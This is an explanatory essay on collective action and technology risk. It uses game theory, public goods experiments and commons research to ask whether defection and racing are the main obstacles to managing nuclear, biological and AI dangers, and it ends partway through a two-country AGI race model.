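# Is defection the main obstacle to managing dangerous technology? Free-riding, races and the conditions for cooperation

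## The claim that defection is the main obstacle

In a collective action problem, several people, firms or states would all be better off if all of them acted in a certain way, but each has a reason to act otherwise. Fishing fleets that empty a shared sea are the standard example. Since 1945 scientists and philosophers have applied the idea to technologies that could kill on a very large scale, first nuclear weapons, then engineered pathogens, and more recently advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them conclude that caution is difficult more because whoever holds back alone loses ground to rivals than because people don't know what caution requires. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to *cooperate* is to take the action that is best for the group if everyone takes it. To *defect* is to take the action that serves oneself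 at the group's expense. The claim is that defection is the main obstacle to managing dangerous technology.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of this claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black one so far to luck. He uses nuclear fission as an example. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long, and he expects many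 cities would have burned.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

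- States cannot watch and intercept the people in their territory reliably enough to rule out acts that nearly everyone abhors.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as they do among real human beings. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

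Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

He then sorts the possible black balls into four types.

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** mass destruction becomes so easy that the few individuals or small groups who want it will bring it about.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
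- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a discovery carries a hidden danger, so that people who mean no harm set off the catastrophe, as in the remote possibility that a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter.

Defection in the ordinary sense, by normally motivated actors who respond to incentives, drives only the safe first strike and the worse global warming. In the "easy nukes" case the destroyer has very unusual values, and better relations between governments would not change them. Hidden dangers fall outside the claim by definition, because Bostrom requires that such a disaster spring "from bad luck, not coordination failure": the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated. So the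 typology that writers most often cite for the importance of cooperation leaves a good deal of room for other causes. (How much room is hard to say. Counting types tells us nothing about how probable each one is.)

One of Bostrom's examples shows how the causes can mix. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have tested the weapon anyway. The danger in this case comes from a fact of physics that nobody yet knows, but competition with a rival prevents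 people from finding it out in time. Bostrom therefore classes the case with the safe first strike. He adds that a race to build machine superintelligence could work the same way, if the leading developer had to either launch an unsafe system or give up the lead to someone who would take greater risks.

Bostrom's real-world evidence for the weakness of cooperation is the nuclear arms race. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. Eliminating all or most of the weapons would have reduced it substantially and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, and he calls this the "most obvious collective action problem" that the world has failed to solve.

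### Blunter versions

Jeffrey Ladish starts from Bostrom's urn and states the claim in his title, *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*. He thinks people take the largest risks because they fear that a rival will get there first. That fear drove the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and many of them again when they went on to the hydrogen bomb, which was hundreds of times more powerful. His strongest example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. As far as anyone knows, the United States had nothing comparable at the time, but Soviet leaders suspected that it might, and that was enough for them to go ahead. If that reading is right, a state may defect against a rival that is holding back.

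The essay makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. Ladish writes that avoiding black balls is a problem of uncertainty as well as coordination, and that international coordination is necessary but not sufficient, since a fully cooperative world could still draw one by accident. In *Exchange from my facebook between Robin Hanson and myself* he also accepted that technology might stay below the fatal level for the next few centuries. He made the strong claim only about spans of a thousand to a hundred thousand years, and Hanson, an economist, objected that Ladish was assuming much more than that technology improves. A claim about such long spans is not much help in identifying what blocks safety now.

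Kristian Rönn makes the strongest version of this claim. Existential Hope describes him as an entrepreneur formerly affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's old institute at Oxford. *Darwinian traps and existential risks*, which summarizes part of his book *The Darwinian Trap*, calls global coordination "arguably the most critical challenge facing humanity today". Rönn attributes the difficulty to natural selection, which he thinks acts on firms and states as it does on organisms and rewards whatever survives in the short run. He calls such pressures "Darwinian demons"; other writers use "multipolar trap" or "Moloch" for much the same thing.

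Rönn's most useful point here is that a safety measure does nothing until people use it, and they may not want to. He cites a 2016 study in *Science* in which most people agreed that self-driving cars should protect everyone on the road, including pedestrians, even at the expense of those inside, but were three times less likely to buy such a car themselves. Car buyers are very different from military planners, so the study shows that this pattern exists but not how strong it is among states. In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. The pedestrian's injury is an externality of the buyer's choice, and the buyer doesn't take it into account.

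### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, to model why this happens. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a *payoff* for each player that depends on what everyone chooses. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. Here the players are two states, A and B, and each decides whether to hold back from a dangerous technology (cooperate) or press ahead with it (defect). The payoffs come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, with A's first in each cell.

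| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard labels for the four payoffs. A player who defects alone gets the temptation payoff, T (5), while the other player gets the "sucker" payoff, S (0). If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R (3), and if both defect, each gets the punishment, P (1). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

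If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases. An action that is best for a player whatever the others do is called a *dominant strategy*. B faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

That outcome is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own. If both defect, a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can rise from 3 to 5 by defecting. Promises do not help, because even if B believes A's promise to hold back, B's best reply is still to press ahead.

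The payoffs show the externality if we treat them as amounts of money, as Axelrod does. When B cooperates, A gains 2 by defecting and B loses 3. When B defects, A gains 1 by defecting and B loses 4. In both cases the harm is greater than A's gain, but B bears it.

Axelrod's example is two industrial nations with trade barriers. Both would gain if both removed them, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. A race for a dangerous technology may not have payoffs in this order. If the result would kill both the winner and the loser, it makes little sense to give the winner the highest payoff, 5.

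### The argument in five premises

With these terms the claim becomes an argument that one can check piece by piece.

1. Some technologies endanger everyone, including people who had no part in developing them.
2. Each actor gains by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.
3. Nobody can compel the actors to hold back.
4. If all of them held back, the danger would be manageable.
5. No other obstacle matters as much.

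The first four, if true, show that defection is an obstacle to safety, but only the last shows that it is the main one.

Some people doubt premise 2, that the real world is a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common wisdom that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. She grants that an average person would face obstacles, but points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. It would be strange for a player who believes this to press ahead, unless he also believes that the others will do so regardless.

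The case for premise 3 rests partly on the absence of a world government and partly on how long agreements take. Bostrom observes that states need years to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions to carry it out, and that one state may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. Once a danger becomes clear, the safeguards may have to work much sooner than that. Premise 4 is the one that hidden dangers threaten, since actors who do not know that a technology is deadly have no reason to cooperate in avoiding it.

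Premise 5 depends on what "main" means. Showing that cooperation is necessary does not establish that defection is the main obstacle, because many things can be necessary at once. A stricter test is to call an obstacle the main one if removing it alone would lower the risk more than removing any other alone.

Suppose the world avoids a catastrophe only if someone has found a safety measure that works, with probability *k*, and all the relevant actors adopt it, with probability *a*. If the two are independent, the chance of safety is *k* × *a*. Ending defection would set *a* to 1 and raise the chance to *k*, while ending ignorance would set *k* to 1 and raise it to *a*, so defection is the main obstacle exactly when *k* is larger than *a*. For example, if *k* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.3, the chance of safety is 24 per cent. Universal cooperation would raise it to 80 per cent, but perfect knowledge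 would raise it only to 30 per cent. If the two values were swapped, perfect knowledge would help more, even though cooperation would be just as necessary as before.

By this test, Bostrom and Ladish do not defend premise 5. Bostrom lists the lack of policing within states alongside the lack of governance between them, and Ladish lists uncertainty alongside coordination. Rönn comes closest to defending it, but he also calls the technical work of making AI safe a necessary goal.

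### People cooperate all the time

The obvious objection is that this view is too pessimistic, because people cooperate every day. Strangers on several continents work together to make a pencil, most people pay for what they take from a shop, and modern states collect taxes from millions of people who would each prefer to keep the money.

The reply is that such cooperation often depends on courts, since a supplier who breaks a contract can expect to pay damages. In other cases it depends on reputation. Axelrod describes diamond markets in which traders exchange goods worth millions of dollars on a handshake, because they know they will deal with each other again and again. And much everyday exchange is no dilemma at all, since buyer and seller both gain on the spot. Adam Smith's invisible hand describes cases like this, in which pursuing self-interest also serves the common good.

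Rival powers may lack all of these supports. No court can make a nuclear-armed state keep its word. Reputation works only if others notice a breach, and a hidden laboratory is harder to notice than an unpaid bill. It also requires that the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, which a state may doubt if it thinks the technology will give one side a permanent lead. Restraint also brings no immediate gain, because its reward is avoiding a disaster that may be decades away.

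The qualifier "may" is justified, though. Axelrod agrees that nations face each other in "a state of near anarchy", but holds that cooperation needs no central authority if the parties expect to meet again and care enough about those future meetings. Ladish credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with more success than many people thought possible, since only nine countries had the bomb 75 years after Hiroshima.

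In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Buck Shlegeris describes two opposite readings of that record. Some people look at the near misses and conclude that humans cannot be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. Others conclude that humans handle it well, because no nuclear weapon has detonated in war or by accident since 1945. Shlegeris leans towards the first view.

Rönn has another reason to distrust the good record. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, he concedes that cooperation is everywhere in nature, from genes in a genome to individuals in a society, but says this may be survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that lasted. He imagines ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, in which a gene for ruinous consumption keeps appearing. After 126 generations, only one room still holds life. Its inhabitants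 look back on an unbroken history and wrongly conclude that life is robust.

The reasoning is sound for failures that leave nobody to record them, and it weakens any comfort we take from having survived the Cold War. But it doesn't apply to the ordinary record of treaties, fisheries and arms agreements, where failure leaves plenty of witnesses. Rönn himself cites the cod fishery of the Grand Banks, which collapsed from overfishing while people were there to record it.

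## Free-riding on public goods

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, but the cod fishery of the Grand Banks had a great many users, and most dangerous technologies will also involve more than two players. Economists study these larger dilemmas with the theory of *public goods*. A good is public if its provider cannot stop anyone from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives the classic example of a lighthouse. The light benefits all ships, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it, and no ship uses it up. To *free-ride* is to enjoy a public good while leaving others to provide it.

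A lower risk of catastrophe has both properties. If one country pays for a network of laboratories that catches an engineered virus early, people everywhere escape the pandemic. The country cannot reserve the benefit for its own citizens, and their safety does not reduce anyone else's. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* treats avoiding an existential risk (one that could destroy humanity) as a public good.

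Some safety measures are private goods, though. A bunker holds a limited number of people, and its owner can keep others out. A carmaker whose brakes fail less often can charge more for its cars. Free-riding is a problem only for measures that largely benefit people who did not contribute to them.

### The public goods game

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a standard version of the game. Four players hold 20 tokens each. They decide at the same time how many to keep and how many to put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A player's payoff is therefore

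20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

A player gets back 0.4 of each token he contributes. Contributing all 20 therefore loses him 12 whatever the others do, so his dominant strategy is to contribute nothing. But his 20 tokens would also have given the other three players 8 each. If all four reason this way, they keep their tokens and end with 20 each, when they could have had 32 each by contributing everything.

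In general, a game with *n* players and a private return of *a* per token poses a dilemma when *a* < 1 < *na*. If *a* were above 1, each player would gain by contributing, so there would be no dilemma. If *na* were below 1, contributions would return less to the group than they cost, so the group would do better not to contribute.

The table also shows that a group of four, unlike a group of two, can tolerate some free-riding and still gain from cooperation. When one player gives nothing, the three contributors still get 24 each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. But any one of the three could get 36 by giving nothing too.

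People in laboratory experiments behave somewhat less selfishly than this. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments, in which players at first contributed an average of 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens. By the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. Fehr and Gächter explain the decline by arguing that many people are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others give but hate being taken advantage of. If they are right, a few selfish players can end cooperation in a group where most people would have preferred to cooperate, and a count of defectors in the last round will overstate how many people wanted to defect.

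Within a country, the usual remedy for free-riding is taxation. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, describes the most persuasive justification of the state as one based on the need for public goods. No government can tax the whole world, however. Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), concludes that arrangements among states must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep them even though no outside authority can compel it to.

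### Group size and the member who pays alone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. In a large group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, nobody notices whether a given member contributes, and organizing everyone costs more. Olson thought such groups need coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. One example is insurance that a trade union offers only to its members.

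The point about shares does not fully apply to pure public goods, because one person's use does not reduce another's. If the game above had 40 players and each token still returned 0.4 to everyone, a contributor would lose the same 0.6 per token. Players would still keep their tokens, but the waste would be greater, because each token contributed would be worth 16 to the group instead of 1.6. For a danger that threatens everybody, Olson's points about notice and organization therefore matter more than the dilution of the benefit.

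Olson also described an exception, the "privileged" group, in which one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Suppose a warning system against engineered viruses costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion in expected damage worldwide, with the benefit divided among countries in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with a quarter of world output gains $25 billion and will pay the whole bill if it has to. If the largest country had only 5 per cent of world output, it would gain $5 billion and nobody would pay. Olson noted that the smaller members of a privileged group exploit the largest, because they benefit without paying.

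The large country also stops spending too early. If another $10 billion would prevent a further $30 billion in losses worldwide, the large country's share of that benefit is $7.5 billion, so it will not spend the money.

Barrett agrees that inequality among countries makes public goods easier to supply. His example is United Nations peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council have the most say over which operations to support and pay most of the cost. He adds that the more widely they share the cost, the greater the pressure to change the voting rules or the membership. Likewise, a country that pays for everyone's safety may expect to set the safety standards.

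### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

It is hard to exclude people from a shared pasture or fishery, just as it is from a lighthouse's light, but what one user takes from a pasture or fishery is gone for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but does 20 worth of damage to the grazing. The damage falls equally on all ten, so the owner bears 2 and comes out 8 ahead, while the other nine lose 18 between them. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture fails. Hardin proposed two solutions, private ownership and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

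In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described real pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, no one was allowed to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Hardin had treated the herders as unable to talk to each other or make rules, but Ostrom's villagers did both.

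Her successful cases had several conditions in common:

- The users knew who had a right to the resource and where it ended.
- The rules suited local conditions, and those who lived under them could change them.
- The users, or people answerable to them, watched for violations.
- Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences.
- Disputes could go to a cheap local forum.
- Higher authorities respected the users' right to organize.

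Some of these carry over to states. States write the treaties that bind them, and there may be no more states able to build the most dangerous technologies than there are people in a village. But it is much harder to draw a boundary around knowledge than around a meadow, and graduated penalties work only if the community survives the first offence. Unlike the villagers, rival powers also cannot easily see what their neighbours are doing or rely on courts to deal with outsiders. Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that a commons always ends in ruin, but it gives much less reason to expect that rival states will manage one.

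### Punishing free-riders

If nobody can fine a free-rider, the other players can respond only by not contributing, which also hurts those who were still cooperating. In an experiment with 112 students, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000, Fehr and Gächter tested what happens when players can punish one another directly.

After each round, the computer showed what every group member had contributed, and players could then assign punishment points to each other. Each point reduced the target's earnings from that round by a tenth. Assigning points cost the punisher tokens, from 1 for one point to 30 for ten. Some students played all ten rounds with the same three people ("partners"), while others changed groups every round ("strangers"). Every student also played ten rounds without punishment, for comparison.

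The threat of punishment changed contributions a great deal. It would have changed nothing if all the players cared only about money, because none would have paid to punish. The table gives average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 3.2 | 18.2 |

One group of partners contributed nothing in its last round without punishment and everything in its last round with it. Players mostly punished those who contributed less than others. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two thirds of his earnings as a result. When Fehr and Gächter asked other students how they would feel about such a person, most reported strong anger. Fehr and Gächter suggest that this anger makes the threat of punishment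 credible.

In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and strangers only from the ninth. By the tenth round, the gains were roughly 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers.

Punishment does not always produce this eventual gain. Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants and 147,618 decisions. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, because punishing can cost more than the extra cooperation is worth. The features also interact. For example, whether a longer game makes punishment more effective depends on whether the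 players can communicate.

In the World Bank background paper *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin concludes from earlier research of this kind that governments should have ways to punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation, and should promptly publish information about who cooperates.

The results for students may not apply to states, though. Players received accurate reports of contributions, which no treaty partner can count on, and never learned who had punished them. A state that imposes sanctions does so openly and has to consider how the other side may retaliate.

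### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Contributions to many public goods do not count equally, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the amount supplied may depend on the sum of all contributions (total effort), the smallest one (weakest link) or the largest one (best shot). Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and Anomaly (2009) summarizes Barrett's cases in a review with the same title.

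The ozone layer is a total-effort good, because the damage from refrigerants and other industrial chemicals was proportional to the world's total emissions of them. A country that cut its emissions bore the full cost and shared the benefit with everyone, as in the game with the 0.4 return, so the temptation to free-ride was strong. But not every country has to contribute to such a good. Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to make much difference to the climate.

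Vision of Earth gives biological weapons research as an example of a weakest-link problem, since a single country that continues it could endanger all the others. To see how this changes the incentives, suppose each of the four players gets 1.6 tokens for every token contributed by whoever gives least. If all give 20, each ends with 32, as before. But if one player keeps his tokens, the return falls to zero for everyone and he ends with only the 20 he kept, so he does best by cooperating when the others do.

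He needs assurance, because if he gives 20 and anyone else gives nothing, he ends with 0. If each player gives either everything or nothing, giving is worth the risk only if he thinks the chance that all the others will give is above 20/32, or 62.5 per cent. With three others who decide independently, he has to be about 86 per cent sure of each one, and with nine others, about 95 per cent. Cooperation among many players can therefore fail in a weakest-link problem even though nobody wants to free-ride.

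Efforts to provide a public good can also fail because one participant is unable to do its part. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggests that the eradication of smallpox may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Penalties would not have made up for the lack of access to patients in a war zone. In such cases stronger states do better to help the weakest, and Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself be a collective good.

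This result assumes that a holdout gains nothing by holding out. A government that expects an advantage worth more than 12 tokens from a secret weapons programme will defect even if it is certain that everyone else will comply, and one defector is enough to undo the others' efforts. The weakest link is therefore the easiest of the three cases if everyone wants only safety, but it may be the hardest if any government wants the weapon.

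A vaccine against an engineered virus is a best-shot good, provided that its discoverer shares it. Once one laboratory has a working vaccine, a second adds little. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token of the largest contribution returns 1.6 to each player. If one player contributed all 20 and the others nothing, the contributor would end with 32 and the other three with 52 each. Somebody should be willing to contribute, although each would rather someone else did. If the return were only 0.4, a lone contributor would end with 8, so nobody would volunteer, even though the four together would gain 12. Barrett's chapter describes real gaps of this kind: effective vaccines exist for diseases that strike worldwide, but researchers had not developed them for diseases that threaten only the poorest countries, because those who could pay had little to gain.

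Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in the laboratory. They expected the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Free-riding on a best-shot good does little harm if one player contributes, because the others' contributions would have been largely redundant. When supply depends on total effort, every free-rider reduces it.

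Real cases can mix the types. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) deals with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, softened versions of the pure cases, and finds that suitable institutions increase cooperation in both. Vision of Earth lists artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology among the technologies that may create weakest-link risks. But finding a safety measure that works (the probability *k* in the formula *k* × *a* above) is often a best-shot problem, and only getting all the relevant actors to adopt it (*a*) resembles a weakest-link problem. A country can free-ride on the search for a measure and still do its full part in adopting it.

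### A target the group must reach

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied groups that had to reach a fixed target to avoid a disaster. Six players began with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement on climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing what they had left, depending on the version of the game.

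A player who gives an equal share of the target, €20, keeps €20 if the group reaches it. A player in a group that gives nothing can expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent, so reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only in the first version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated that version, reports that most groups in the original experiment failed, and that only about half succeeded even at a risk of 90 per cent. Popular Science (2008) oversimplified this result by presenting it as a forecast that humans have a fifty-fifty chance of cooperating on the climate. The figure comes from one version of a game with small stakes, and in the version with the lowest risk, a group that cared only about money was right not to pursue the target.

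Some groups failed even at 90 per cent. Free-riding is not a dominant strategy there, because a player whose contribution decides whether the group reaches the target should pay up to €36 to save the rest of their money. But some players can still free-ride without causing the group to fail. If two players give nothing and the other four give €30 each, the group reaches €120. The four keep €10 each, which is better than the €4 they could expect if the group failed, and the two keep all €40. Everyone would like to be one of the two, and if too many try, the group misses the target.

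*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Genuine free-riders did not change their behavior, but the more cooperative players tolerated the shortfall for longer and kept investing. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation collapses when players do not know the threshold at which the danger begins.

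### Free-riding and racing

A free-rider wants a public good to exist but wants others to provide it, while a racer wants to get somewhere first and benefits only if others arrive later. Both defect, and writers on dangerous technology often treat them as one problem. Fehr and Gächter's example of a queue at a petrol station comes close to a pure race. A driver who pushes in gains time only because the others wait. If every driver pushes in, they are served no sooner on average, and the chaos leaves them all worse off.

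A race can leave a group much worse off even when no one has a reason to free-ride. If the return in the four-player game where contributions are summed rises from 0.4 to 1.1, each player does better by contributing. When all four give 20 tokens, they get 88 each, while a player who alone keeps his tokens gets 86. Now suppose a prize of 10 goes to whoever keeps the most tokens, shared equally in a tie. If all contribute, each gets 90.5, but a player who alone keeps his tokens gets 96. Keeping them is the better choice however many of the others contribute. All four therefore keep their tokens and end with 22.5 each, a total of 272 less than if they had all contributed.

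Free-riding and races therefore need different remedies. Sharing the cost of a safety measure, or making it cheaper, weakens the motive to free-ride but does not reduce the prize for coming first. Olson's large member can pay for a virus warning system for the whole world, but if it stops developing a weapon on its own, a rival may take the lead. Fear also matters more in a race. A state whose neighbours free-ride on its vaccine research pays more than its share, while a state that loses a weapons race may be unable to defend itself. A state may therefore race without any wish to win, as Soviet leaders did with biological weapons if Ladish's account is right.

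The same company may both leave safety research to others, hoping to copy their results, and cut short the tests of its own product to launch first. A common research fund would make up for the missing research, but the company would still have the same reason to cut its tests short.

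## Which game a technology race is

Premise 2 is that each actor gains by pressing ahead, whatever the others do. This is true by definition in a prisoner's dilemma. But two rivals who can each hold back or press ahead may be in a different game, and in some games a player who trusts the other to hold back does better by holding back too.

Three payoff comparisons determine which game a race is. A player chooses between T and R if the other cooperates, and between P and S if the other defects. Comparing R with P shows whether the two would gain anything by agreeing to cooperate.

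### Four games with the same two choices

The first row of the table shows Axelrod's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the other games comes from swapping two payoffs that are adjacent in the order T, R, P, S.

| Game | T | R | P | S | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect, though both would prefer cooperation |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on trust |
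| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One defects and the other gives way |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Both defect, and both prefer it that way |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need something that changes the payoffs. A fine of 2.5 on anyone who defects would lower T to 2.5 and P to −1.5, and each player would then do better by cooperating whatever the other did. Where nobody can impose a fine, the threat of retaliation in later rounds may have the same effect.

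The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare for himself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the first. With the payoffs in the table, a player should cooperate if he thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above one third. As in a weakest-link problem, each player needs assurance that the other will cooperate. Inspections give more assurance than a promise alone, which gives little because even a player who intends to defect would rather the other cooperated (he gets 3 instead of 1) and so has a reason to lie.

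In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A crash is the worst outcome for both. Each driver therefore gains by convincing the other that he cannot swerve, but they crash if both make themselves unable to swerve. The remedy is to make it easier to give way. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles after the United States promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

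In Deadlock, the two sides have nothing to negotiate. If two states each believe that a new weapon will make them safer even if the other has it too, neither will want a treaty against it until it changes its mind about the weapon.

An outside observer can't easily tell these games apart, because both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, and in a stag hunt without trust. A race between two states therefore does not show that either would have gained by racing if its rival had held back. The Soviet biological weapons programme, as Ladish describes it, fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Only evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done if they had trusted the Americans could settle which it was.

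### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) how states that want only to be safe can end up in a race. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, the first state sees this as hostile and arms further, and all end up less secure. Jervis used the stag hunt to describe the problem. Even if every government prefers mutual restraint, none can be sure of the others' intentions, and a friendly neighbour may have a hostile government in ten years.

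In his account, how bad the dilemma gets depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. Even peaceful states have reason to arm early or strike first when attack is easier and the weapons look the same.

AI does badly on the second point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The same technology can also strengthen a country's cyber defences or break through another's. Two rivals may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and may even go to war, each expecting to win.

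Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing a first strike to disarm the enemy. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). But a state that wrongly fears a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

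Another remedy that follows from Jervis's analysis is to raise S, the payoff to a state that cooperates while the other defects. A state that could survive being cheated can risk cooperating. For example, a country with a secure nuclear deterrent risks less by signing an arms treaty than one that would be defenceless if the other side broke it.

### A model with two countries

To find out which game the AI race is, one has to say where the payoffs come from. The simplest attempt comes from the RAND Corporation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose once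 and at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. (A second version has them choose again in every round until AGI arrives.)

The country that comes first gets A. The other gets B, which is worth something because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country that holds back comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either of them accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The four payoffs are therefore:

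- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

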